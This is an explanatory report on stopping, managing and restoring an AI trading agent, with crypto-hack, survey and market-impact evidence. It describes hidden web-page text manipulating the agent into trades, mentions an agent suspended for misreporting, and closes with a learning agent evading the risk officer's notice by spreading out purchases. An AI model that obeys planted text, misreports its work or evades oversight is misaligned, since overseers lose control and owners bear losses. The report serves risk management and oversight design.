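A theft from Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026 shows how a pause can help even when it comes too late to prevent a loss. Kelp issues a crypto token called rsETH and runs a bridge, a program that moves the token between blockchains. The attacker forged a message that someone had locked up 116,500 rsETH on another chain. Kelp relied on a single service to verify such messages, according to Galaxy, a crypto finance firm, and that service accepted the forgery. At 17:35 UTC the bridge released the tokens, worth about $292 million.

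The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp's emergency key holders paused its main contracts at 18:21. A single command covered deposits, withdrawals, the price feed and the token. The attacker tried and failed to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million, at 18:26 and again at 18:28.

The pause therefore saved about a quarter of the $391 million that the attacker tried to take, with five minutes to spare. It couldn't recover the rest. The attacker had already deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens on Aave, a separate lending platform, according to OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security firm. Aave had to freeze its rsETH markets.

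If the bridge had held large releases for an hour, the pause would have taken effect 14 minutes before the first $292 million could be released. This assumes Kelp's staff would have noticed a queued payment as quickly as they noticed missing money.

A treasury can also lose the power to pause. In November 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Balancer, a crypto exchange protocol. An automatic system froze the newer pools within about 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*, but the power to pause the older ones had expired. ForkLog reported that the main losses came from the older pools, and the security firm BlockSec found that the inability to pause them also allowed copycat attacks.

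Developers may let pause powers expire because the people who hold them can abuse them or lose control of them. The crypto exchange Drift lost about $280 million in April 2026 after an attacker took over its security council's administrative powers, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Days earlier, Drift had moved to a council in which two of five members could act without a time delay, according to QuillAudits, which sells monitoring for such changes. A delay on transfers of administrative power would have given Drift a chance to spot the takeover before the attacker could use it. A treasury's emergency keys should separate the power to pause from the power to move money or change the contract.

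### How many banks have a working kill switch?

Nobody knows how many financial firms could carry out a stop like this. A widely reported survey, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), shows only which part of AI incident response respondents considered their institution's weakest. It asked 230 US banking professionals in April: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of these, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures and 34.35% chose model kill-switch protocols. The other 28% chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

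American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds together the survey's two most common answers. But the survey counted people rather than banks, and it asked them to name their institution's weakest area, so it can't show how many banks lack a kill switch or failure reporting. The 34.35% who chose kill switches would include people whose bank had a decent one but even better plans for everything else, and someone whose bank had no kill switch could be among the 37.83% who chose regulatory reporting if that was worse.

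Wolters Kluwer added to the confusion when its press release (2026) described the 34.35% as respondents saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which the question hadn't asked. Corporate Compliance Insights reported more accurately that about 72% had named one or the other as the area where they felt least prepared. The survey is still weak evidence that many bankers worry about their ability to stop a model, but it can't be used to estimate how often a stop would fail.

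### Testing the stop

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch a bank hasn't tested in production "isn't a control". Stephen T recommends that firms set a target for how long full deactivation takes after the decision to stop, and run regular exercises to check that they meet it. Full deactivation means that the credentials, sessions and tool access of the agent and any helpers no longer work.

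The invented fund could aim to block new orders within one second of the officer's decision and disable the last live credential within one minute. The clock should stop only when a tester has tried every credential and all have failed. Staff should separately time the period from the first alert to the decision, because at Knight a one-second stop would have made no difference while staff were still looking for a repair.

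To make a drill realistic, the agent can place an order for one share at a price far from the market, start a helper and schedule a $1 payment to another of the fund's accounts. Staff then carry out the procedure without knowing how many credentials are active. A half-hour drill forgoes less than $8,000 in expected gains. The fallback manager should take part, because American Banker's sources also warned that switching off an AI system without a fallback can itself cause an incident. If the agent keeps learning as it trades, the firm should exclude drills from its training data.

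Some drills should include a deliberate failure.

| What fails | What may stay active | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway doesn't respond | Any order that can still reach a broker | Phone every broker and have them disable the fund's electronic access |
| One broker doesn't confirm cancellations | Resting orders at that broker | Plan for both outcomes until the broker confirms |
| A helper is missing from the firm's list | Its login, orders and scheduled tasks | Search the brokers' records for credentials that nobody recognises |
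| The risk officer can't be reached | Everything | Let a named deputy give the order |
| An on-chain pause misses one contract | Payments or trades through that contract | Pause it separately and remove the agent's permission there |

A stop is more likely to be incomplete when an agent has more access. Suppose it has ten credentials, and staff have a 99% chance of revoking each one in time. If the failures are independent, about one stop in ten would leave at least one credential working. With two credentials, that chance falls to about 2%. Giving the agent fewer credentials would help more than training staff to carry out the same procedure faster.

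A few successful drills don't prove much either. If the stop failed 22% of the time, the fund would still have about a 5% chance of passing 12 quarterly drills in a row. An automatic test every trading day, using a spare credential, would give much stronger evidence about the software. After 250 passes, a failure rate above about 1.2% would be unlikely. The daily test wouldn't show whether the officer answers the phone or a broker follows instructions, so the fund would also need the quarterly drills.

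## Managing the assets while the system is suspended

After the risk officer withdrew the agent's authority at 11:15, the invented fund still owned hundreds of millions of dollars of securities, and the agent's eleven sales of insurance shares had not been reversed. Suspending an AI system stops it from making new decisions, but the positions it has already taken keep gaining and losing value while staff investigate.

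The fallback manager can hold a position, hedge it, sell it gradually, sell it at once or hand it to another manager. To compare these options, the fallback manager must estimate the cost of selling.

### The square-root estimate

A large sale pushes down the price that the seller receives, which traders call market impact. A common estimate is:

cost as a share of value ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

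Suppose the mandate had no limit on single holdings, and the agent bought just under its daily ceiling for four days. The fund now holds $100 million of a share that trades $200 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. Selling the whole position would cost about:

2% × √(100 ÷ 200) ≈ 1.4%, or $1.4 million

If the fund waits a day instead, the standard deviation of the position's value is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The $1.4 million cost of selling is an expected loss, whereas the $2 million is the typical size of a price move that is about as likely to be a gain as a loss. Selling makes sense if the fund can't absorb a large one-day loss, or if staff have reason to think the share is overpriced.

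The first $50 million of the position would cost less to sell than the second. Selling it would cost about 1%, or $0.5 million, and would halve the risk of waiting. Selling the second $50 million would cost another $0.9 million.

Strong evidence supports the estimate. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, calls it one of the most robust regularities found in the past 30 years. *Market Impact* (2022), a review, finds that single trades move prices erratically, but large orders, which traders split into many trades, follow the square-root pattern in very different markets.

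But the fund's order is 50% of volume, which is outside the range where the pattern is reliable. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the pattern held relatively well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the sale also has to be neither too fast nor too slow for the pattern to hold. Trying to sell $100 million in ten minutes could cost far more than 1.4%.

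If the fund spreads the sale over five days, it sells 10% of the $1 billion that trades in that time. Volatility over five days is √5 times the daily figure, or about 4.5%, so the estimate becomes:

4.5% × √(100 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4%

A slower sale therefore isn't cheaper by this formula, though the estimate is more trustworthy.

Other details suggest that 1.4% is too high in a calm market. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) defines impact as the price change between an order's first and last trades. Early trades get better prices, so if the price follows the square-root path throughout the sale, the average cost is two-thirds of the final change, which comes to about $0.9 million in total. The simple formula also leaves out a multiplier that researchers estimate from data. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026)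 put it at 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. But Apple is unusually easy to trade, and the researchers had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same order.

In a crisis, the error can be in the opposite direction. If volatility doubles to 4% and volume halves to $100 million, the same formula gives 4%, or $4 million.

### Hold, hedge, sell or transfer

The table compares the options for the $100 million position during a five-day suspension. The hedge is a $100 million short sale of an industry ETF that has a daily volatility of 1.4% and a correlation of 0.7 with the share.

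| Option | Estimated cost | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for five days | None | $4.5 million |
| Hedge with the ETF | About $0.1 million, plus the cost of borrowing | $3.2 million |
| Sell $20 million at the end of each day | $1.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Sell evenly over one day | $1.4 million, perhaps much more | $1.2 million |
| Transfer to another manager | Fees | $4.5 million until the manager acts |

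The hedge removes less than a third of the risk, because much of the share's movement is unrelated to its industry. The hedge is still good value at this price, but a strict close-only mode would block it. The short sale can also lose money while the share falls, so somebody has to watch both positions.

A fund can transfer a position to another manager without selling it. The custodian keeps the shares, and the board gives a different firm authority to trade them. This is useful when nobody at the first firm understands the portfolio the agent built. The new manager needs a contract and time to study the portfolio, so a fund that wants this option should sign the contract in advance.

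Holding is a sensible default for listed shares that fit the mandate and that the fund bought without borrowing. Other positions may need action during the suspension, because options expire, lenders can recall shares that the fund has sold short, and a broker can demand more collateral. The fallback manager needs a calendar of known deadlines that doesn't depend on the agent's notes.

A position that breaches a limit is better suited to gradual sale. Closing immediately suits positions whose losses could exceed the money behind them, such as options that an agent might sell as insurance against a market crash.

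### What can be undone

Most mistakes that an agent makes in the market are permanent, even when everyone agrees that they were mistakes.

| Transaction | How the fund could undo it |
|---|---|
| Order that hasn't filled | Cancel it before somebody trades against it |
| Trade that hasn't settled | Persuade the exchange to cancel it or the other side to agree |
| Settled trade | Make an opposite trade at the current price |
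| Bank wire | Ask the recipient's bank to return the money, which usually requires the recipient's consent |
| On-chain transfer | Ask the recipient to send it back, or ask the token's issuer to freeze it if the issuer has that power |

US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but a firm normally has to request this within 30 minutes. The exchanges judge a trade by how far its price was from the market, whatever the reason for the trade. After Knight Capital's faulty router traded 154 stocks in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades only in the six whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The hypothetical fund's agent sold its insurance shares at ordinary prices, so those sales would stand, even though hidden text on a web page had caused them.

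The fallback manager also shouldn't rush to buy the shares back. The fund would pay trading costs a second time, and whoever planted the text may be waiting to sell to the fund. The manager should instead base the decision on whether the fund now has less invested in insurers than its mandate requires.

Issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze stolen tokens, which can stop a thief from spending them but doesn't return the money to the treasury. Bitcoin has no freeze function. These limits are another reason not to give an agent unlimited permission to transfer funds.

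### Protecting the owners who stay

News of a suspension may lead some owners to withdraw. In the earlier example, the owners of a tenth of the fund withdrew $50 million, and the owners who stayed paid the $500,000 cost of selling securities.

Swing pricing moves that cost to the owners who leave. On a day with large withdrawals, the fund lowers its share price by the estimated cost of trading, here 1%. The departing owners receive $49.5 million, and the remaining owners keep their full $450 million. If the fund lowers the price by only 0.5%, the remaining owners still pay $250,000, so the method depends on a reasonable estimate of market impact.

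Jin, Kacperczyk, Kahraman and Suntheim found in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds* (2022) that corporate bond funds using swing pricing had smaller outflows in stressed markets than funds with ordinary pricing. This suggests that swing pricing weakens investors' incentive to leave first. Shares in large listed companies are cheaper to trade than corporate bonds, so the effect would probably be smaller in the invented fund.

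A withdrawal limit, or gate, slows payments. Suppose owners of 30% of the fund ask for $150 million on one day, and the gate allows withdrawals of 10% of the fund. The fund pays $50 million, each owner who asked gets a third of their request, and the rest of their money stays exposed to the market. The gate gives the fund time to sell assets, but it can also start the rush it was meant to prevent. In March 2020, rules let US money market funds impose gates once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021) that investors withdrew faster from funds approaching that level. US regulators removed these gates in 2023.

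Suspending dealing stops all withdrawals. It is fair when nobody can value the holdings, because any price would favour either those who leave or those who stay. It is hard to justify merely because an AI system has stopped trading listed shares, which still have market prices. US law wouldn't usually allow it either. Section 22(e) of the Investment Company Act lets a mutual fund delay payment beyond seven days only in narrow circumstances, such as a market closure or an emergency that makes it impractical to sell or value its holdings.

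An EU directive that took effect in April 2026 requires managers of open-ended funds to choose at least two tools of this kind in advance. Choosing in advance is useful here because a board that invents a withdrawal limit on the day of a suspension will look as if it is hiding a loss.

### August 2007

A fund can lose a lot of money by selling at the same time as others that hold similar positions. In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which used computer models to choose shares, had record losses. Many were market-neutral, like FINQ's dollar-neutral fund.

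*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that at least one large market-neutral portfolio had been unwound quickly, probably because its owner needed to meet a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral) or reduce risk. The seller pushed down the prices of shares it owned and pushed up the prices of those it had to buy back. Funds with similar models then lost money on both their long and short positions, and some cut those positions, which extended the losses. CXO Advisory's summary of the paper puts the funds' losses at 5% to 30% in one month.

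"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" uses a simulated strategy because the funds' records weren't available. The strategy bought shares that had recently lagged and sold short those that had risen. It lost 6.85% over three days, then gained 5.92% on Friday 10 August. A fund following it would have recovered most of its loss if it could hold its positions through Friday, but not if it sold on Thursday.

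In a later paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to date the selling. Their simulations suggest a short unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30, and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. They also infer that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August. Anyone who sold after that faced fewer buyers, and a cost estimate based on the previous month's volume would not have reflected this.

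The explanation fits the timing well, but nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first. If many unrelated holdings fall without any news about them, a fallback manager can take this as a warning that other funds may be selling the same shares. A fund that has not borrowed money can stop selling for a few days.

### Situational Awareness, July 2026

Situational Awareness, the heavily indebted hedge fund described earlier, had much less choice. People ran the fund, which invested in AI-related companies such as chip makers and cloud providers. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* reports that the fund's founder, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had no professional investing experience before he launched it.

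The fund lost 67% in July and had to unwind most of its $16 billion of public shares, according to Mint's *Ken Griffin's Citadel sheds over $4 billion of Situational Awareness' bets*, a Reuters story. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, began talks on 29 July and bought most of the shares within a day. NDTV Profit's *Citadel Sold More Than 80% Of Situational Awareness Bets*, a Bloomberg story, reports a discount of more than 10%, which would be more than $1.6 billion on a $16 billion portfolio. That discount is about seven times the 1.4% in the worked example, although Citadel took on a whole portfolio at once in a falling market.

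In the next five trading sessions, CoreWeave rose 47%, SanDisk 33% and SK Hynix 19%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). All three had been among the fund's main holdings. Nobody could count on this rebound, though it makes the sale look terrible, and the sale may have helped cause it by removing the fear of further forced selling. Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award notice from Risk.net.

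Financial Express' *'Very expensive scars'* reports that Aschenbrenner told investors the sale had removed all the fund's borrowing and closed every short position. Lenders could no longer force a sale, and the fund kept its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic. But its relations with lenders suffered. Reuters journalists Sen and Shetti reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that JPMorgan had stopped lending to it.

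Aschenbrenner also described the July selling as "essentially similar to a bank run". Traders knew which shares the fund owned, and those shares came under growing pressure as the fund weakened. An AI-run ETF is more exposed to this because US ETFs generally publish their holdings every day. If such a fund announces that it has suspended its model and will sell certain positions, other traders can sell first. The board has to tell owners about a suspension, but it doesn't have to publish a selling schedule.

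Borrowing made the biggest difference in both episodes. The invented fund owes its broker nothing, so its fallback manager can wait for buyers. If the agent had borrowed $1.5 billion and combined it with the fund's $500 million to buy shares, selling them at a 10% discount would cost the owners 40% of their money, and the lenders could decide when to sell.

### Choosing a fallback

The person or system that takes over has to keep the portfolio within its limits until people know what went wrong, but doesn't have to reproduce the agent's 40 decisions a day.

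| Fallback | How soon it can start | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the agent | Minutes, if the firm saved it and the supplier still offers the model | It has a trading record | Bad data or planted text can mislead it too |
| Simple rule | Seconds | Anyone can check what it will do | It may not cover an unusual event |
| Index portfolio | Days | It needs few decisions | Reaching it may require large trades |
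| Human managers | An hour or more | They can judge a new situation | They may be out of practice |

For the first day, the hypothetical fund could buy nothing, sell only what exceeds a limit, and have a person approve any hedge. That would probably reduce 40 decisions to a handful. Going back to the agent's earlier version is a good choice after a faulty update, but not after the agent reads hidden instructions on a web page, since the same page could cause the same error in both versions.

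An index portfolio makes more sense for a suspension of months. Replacing every holding would cost the $10 million estimated earlier, though the fund could keep any shares already in the index. For a suspension of a few days, the expected gains at stake are only about $0.1 million a day, so the move would cost far more than the fund could expect to save.

### Skills that fade

The human managers may have watched the agent work for years without running a portfolio themselves. Research in other occupations suggests this matters, though none of the studies below tested traders.

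Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the controls. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. A portfolio manager could similarly remember how to place an order but lose the habit of tracking how the fund's positions interact.

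Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload between the periods could explain part of the fall.

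The closest case to finance comes from an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes how staff came to rely on software that handled fixed assets. They discovered how much they had forgotten only after the firm stopped using the software. A fund's managers could also lose skill without noticing, because nothing tests it while the agent works.

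The invented fund could have its fallback manager run the portfolio alone on one day a month. If the manager earned no more than cash on those 12 days, the practice would cost about $1.2 million a year in expected gains. Practising on four days a year would cost $0.4 million. Practice on a simulated copy of the portfolio would be almost free, but it wouldn't reveal a missing login or a broker who doesn't recognise the manager's voice.

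### Taking over in a hurry

People also need time to understand a situation before they can control it. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that people in a driving simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control after automation switched off, even though they had their hands on the wheel much sooner. A portfolio is far more complicated, and even experts with plenty of staff can need hours to understand one. Citadel's senior managers worked through the night to analyse Situational Awareness's positions and how easily they could sell them, according to Dunya News' *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses*, a Reuters story.

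Unlike a driver, a fund with no borrowing can do nothing for an hour. The standard deviation of the change in the invented fund's value over one trading hour is about $1.2 million, a risk the fund takes every hour anyway. The fallback manager should therefore spend the first hour reading, unless a position is close to a limit or a payment is due.

The manager would benefit from a short handover sheet listing the largest positions, linked trades, hedges, loans and dates when action is due. Staff should generate it from the brokers' records every evening. The agent can add its reasons for each position, but the manager shouldn't rely on them if the agent was suspended for misreporting.

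### When people abandon a sound system

A board may also keep the humans in charge for too long. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model forecast, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

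Later experiments only partly support this. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017), found that after a bad forecast, people cut their use of advice more sharply if they thought the advice came from a computer rather than a human. But Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Participants in the 2019 study generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, so the findings are compatible.

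In the most relevant test, *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2023), Germann and Merkle let participants choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the person after a bad result, which is harder to reconcile with Dietvorst and colleagues. But they were young adults in an experiment, and trustees who might have to explain a loss to thousands of pensioners may react differently.

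The evidence gives a board reason to judge the fallback by the same standard as the agent, though it doesn't show that a board will always overreact to an AI system's mistake. If a human manager loses 3% during the suspension and the market explains it, the same explanation should count when the agent loses 3%.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting the fallback manager alter some of the agent's proposals might therefore make the manager more willing to work with the agent again, but such adjustments can make the forecasts worse.

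### When the supplier withdraws the model

A fund may need its fallback even when the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, though its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June, three days after the model's release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

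By luck, US share trading had already closed at 4 p.m., so a fund that used Fable 5 would have had about 64 hours to prepare before the market reopened on Monday. An on-chain treasury trades all weekend, so it would have had no such break. If the order had come at 11 a.m. on a weekday, it could have left any fund with only half of a linked trade completed.

Software companies handled the withdrawal differently. GitLab's incident record *Duo* (2026) describes errors for everyone who selected Fable 5 in its chat product, and users had to choose another model by hand. Notion, which makes workplace software, switched its customers' Fable 5 agents to Claude Opus 4.8. A copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the incident lasted almost 19 days.

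Notion's approach is more convenient, but a fund shouldn't copy it without restrictions. Opus 4.8 could make different trades given the same instructions. If the firm hasn't tested the substitute on saved market situations, a person should approve each trade the substitute proposes. A second Anthropic model also wouldn't help if the government restricted all of Anthropic or if Anthropic's service failed. To cover those cases, the fund needs a model from another supplier, an open-weight model that it runs itself, or a fallback that uses no language model.

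The positions need less attention than after a deviation, because the withdrawal is not evidence of whether the agent's trades were sound. Holding them is usually right, because selling the portfolio would cause the owners a loss over a problem with the supplier.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifier blocks the technique behind the order, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. If the fund's agent writes code to analyse its trades, part of its work could move to a different model in the middle of the day. The firm should therefore treat the restored service as a new model version.

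## Recalibrating the system and returning its authority

While the fallback manager runs the portfolio, the firm has to find out why the agent deviated. The wrong correction can leave the fault in place and add a new one. If a faulty price feed caused a loss and staff respond by retraining the model, the retrained model will still act on wrong prices.

### Finding the cause

The most useful method is to replay the bad decision several times, changing one thing at a time.

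| Cause | What points to it | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The agent decides sensibly once staff correct the recorded prices | Repair the input |
| Software fault | The agent's proposal was sound, but the firm's software sent a different order | Restore the earlier software |
| Supplier's model update | The old model version decides differently on the same inputs | Restore the old version, or rewrite the instructions for the new one |
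| Manipulation | The fault disappears when staff remove one document | Block the source, replace stolen credentials and rewrite the instructions |
| Wrong objective | The agent did what its objective rewards, and that defeats the mandate's purpose | Change the objective |
| Changed markets | The agent decides as before, but the patterns it relies on have weakened in new data | Re-estimate parameters or retrain |
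| Bad luck | Every other test finds nothing, and the loss is within the normal range | Change nothing |

Staff should run each version of the test many times. Suppose the invented fund's agent sells insurance shares in 18 of 20 replays that include the web page with hidden text, and in one of 20 without it. That difference would show that the page affects the agent's sales. If the counts were 12 and eight, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three.

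Causes can also combine. The updated model might have acted on the hidden text when the old one would not have, so that both the page and the update contributed to the problem. Staff would find this only by testing the old and updated models, each with and without the page.

Replay requires a record of all the agent's inputs, including its instructions, notes and tool results. The fund also needs the supplier's cooperation. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that contracts guarantee "replay access", the right to rerun the logged version of a supplier's component with altered inputs. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a supplier can agree without revealing its trade secrets.

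Staff should first check that a replay with nothing changed reproduces the original behaviour. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs (software that simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data). If the firm replays decisions in one program and trades with another, it may blame the agent for a difference between the programs.

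Changed markets and bad luck are the hardest causes to tell apart, because the agent behaves normally in both cases. An agent that has lost its edge takes a year on average to reach a 10% drawdown, and a healthy one takes 1.4 years, so a drawdown is only about 1.4 times as likely in any given period if the edge is gone. If the board saw a 10% chance that the edge was gone before the drawdown, it should raise that estimate to roughly 14% afterward. On this evidence, it is usually best to leave the agent unchanged, though staff may feel obliged to change something after a large loss.

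### What the firm can change

Re-estimating parameters and changing the objective are easy to confuse. Suppose a simple trading program chooses its exposure x to maximise

x × m − (λ ÷ 2) × x² × s²

where m is the expected yearly return above cash at normal exposure, s is the volatility and λ is the penalty for risk. The best exposure is

x = m ÷ (λ × s²)

With m = 5%, s = 10% and λ = 5, x is 1. If new data reduce the estimate of m to 2.5%, the program halves its exposure. Doubling λ has the same effect. The trading team can propose new estimates, which are claims about the market that data can support or contradict, but the board should approve a new λ, because that is a decision about how much risk the owners should bear. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that firms keep a version history of the objective separate from the model's, so that nobody can hide a change in risk appetite in a routine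 update.

Retraining goes further, because it changes the rule that turns data into decisions. A firm that built its own trading policy can do this. The invented fund mostly can't, because it rents a closed language model whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, stay on the supplier's computers. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the supplier still owns the underlying model and decides how long to offer it.

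The fund can change the agent's instructions, tools, documents and stored notes. After the hidden-text incident, staff could tell the agent to ignore commands in web pages. A stronger correction would be to strip hidden text at the gateway and have a separate program that can't place orders read web pages.

The firm may be unable to return to an earlier version. The supplier may have retired the old model, or kept its name and changed the system around it, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 with a new classifier. The firm can avoid this by using an open-weight model and keeping its own copy. It should keep the system disconnected from the market while restoring any version, because Knight Capital's rollback on live servers increased its losses.

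### Fitting to the last loss

After a bad quarter, staff may be tempted to re-estimate the agent's parameters from that quarter alone. The fund's daily result has a standard deviation of $3.15 million, so an average over 60 trading days has a standard error of

$3.15 million ÷ √60 ≈ $0.41 million

The edge staff are trying to measure is about $0.1 million a day, a quarter of the error, so the parameters they choose this way mostly fit the noise in those 60 days.

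With a language model, people make the same mistake by adding instructions. If the agent loses money on banks, someone adds "avoid banks". If it then loses money on oil, someone adds "be careful with oil". After two years the agent has 40 rules, some of which contradict each other. The FSB's June draft advises firms to check for overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and poorly on anything new. It adds that AI may be more prone to overfitting than other quantitative methods.

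A correction can also pass every overall check while changing who or what bears the errors. Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a model that declines suspicious payments. After retraining, the model wrongly starts to treat one group of customers as riskier. The simulated firm adjusts the threshold so that the model still declines 12.5% of payments, and fraud losses barely change. But the share of honest customers who have payments declined rises from 11% to 25% in that group and falls to 5% among everyone else. A trading agent could similarly keep its overall turnover and volatility after recalibration while its mistakes shift to small, hard-to-sell stocks. The firm should therefore compare the old and new versions within each industry and company size, as well as in total.

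### Trying settings until one looks good

The more settings a firm tries, the better the best one will look, even if none of them works. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed, corrects for this. It compares the winner with the result that the luckiest of N worthless settings would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

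Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. V is the variance of an estimated Sharpe ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates it from the number of days T and the winner's daily Sharpe ratio SR:

V = (1 + SR² ÷ 2) ÷ (T − 1)

The final step is

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

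where g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are (0 for a normal distribution) and g₄ how fat their tails are (3 for a normal distribution). The result is roughly the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was only SR₀ would have done worse than the winner did.

Suppose the fund's staff test 100 settings on three years of past data, or 756 trading days. The best has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.2, more than twice what the fund expects from its agent. Assuming normal returns:

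SR = 1.2 ÷ √252 ≈ 0.0756 a day

√V ≈ 0.03645

SR₀ ≈ 0.03645 × (0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680) ≈ 0.0922 a day, or 1.46 a year

DSR ≈ Φ[(0.0756 − 0.0922) × 27.48 ÷ 1.001] ≈ Φ(−0.46) ≈ 32%

The winning setting's Sharpe ratio of 1.2 was lower than the best result expected from 100 worthless settings. It would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.4 to reach a DSR of 95%. The table shows how the same result becomes weaker evidence as the number of settings grows.

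| Settings tried | Yearly Sharpe ratio expected from luck | DSR of a result of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 69% |
| 100 | 1.46 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 12% |

More data lower the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck, but slowly. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that this ratio shrinks with the square root of the years of data, so halving it takes four times as many years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues report that a firm with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. By the formula above, the best of 45 worthless variations would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1 over that period.

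The correction is only as accurate as the count of trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* kept a ledger of every trial, which had reached 545 when it evaluated its main strategies. With only 139 test days, luck alone was expected to produce a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and no strategy came close. Few firms keep such a ledger, and staff forget the settings they abandoned after ten minutes. For the fund's agent, every rewording of the instructions counts as a trial if staff looked at the resulting profits.

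Counting every trial can also be too strict, because nearly identical settings will make nearly the same trades. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that a standard correction for multiple tests no longer applies when the tests depend on each other. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) addresses this by estimating the effective number of independent trials. If the fund's 100 settings amounted to ten independent ones, the DSR would rise from 32% to 69%, still far from convincing.

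None of this helps if the language model was trained on text about the test period. A model trained on text from 2025 may know which companies did well in 2024, which would inflate its profits in a replay of that year. The firm should judge profits only on dates after the model's training data end, which may leave just a few months for a new model.

### Cutting risk after every fall

A firm that reduces the agent's positions after every loss will usually sell low and buy back high. Suppose the fund falls from $500 million to $450 million and the board halves its positions. If the holdings then rise 11.1%, prices are back where they started, but the fund recovers to only $475 million. With its full positions, it would have returned to $500 million.

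Repeated cuts can also gradually shut down a healthy agent. Suppose the board halves the agent's positions after every 5% drawdown, measures the next drawdown from there, and has no rule for restoring them. A healthy agent at full size has its first such drawdown after 3.6 months on average. At half size, the next takes about 17 months more. After about 21 months on average, the agent is therefore trading at a quarter of its intended size, and its expected gain has fallen from $25 million a year to about $6 million. Any cut should come with a date on which the board must reverse it or give a reason to keep it.

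### What a learning system may infer from a stop

A system that learns from its results may also learn from being stopped. If its profits end whenever the risk officer steps in, it can raise its score by avoiding the behaviour the officer dislikes, or by avoiding the officer's notice. For example, an agent stopped for buying four banks in one morning might learn to buy one a day.

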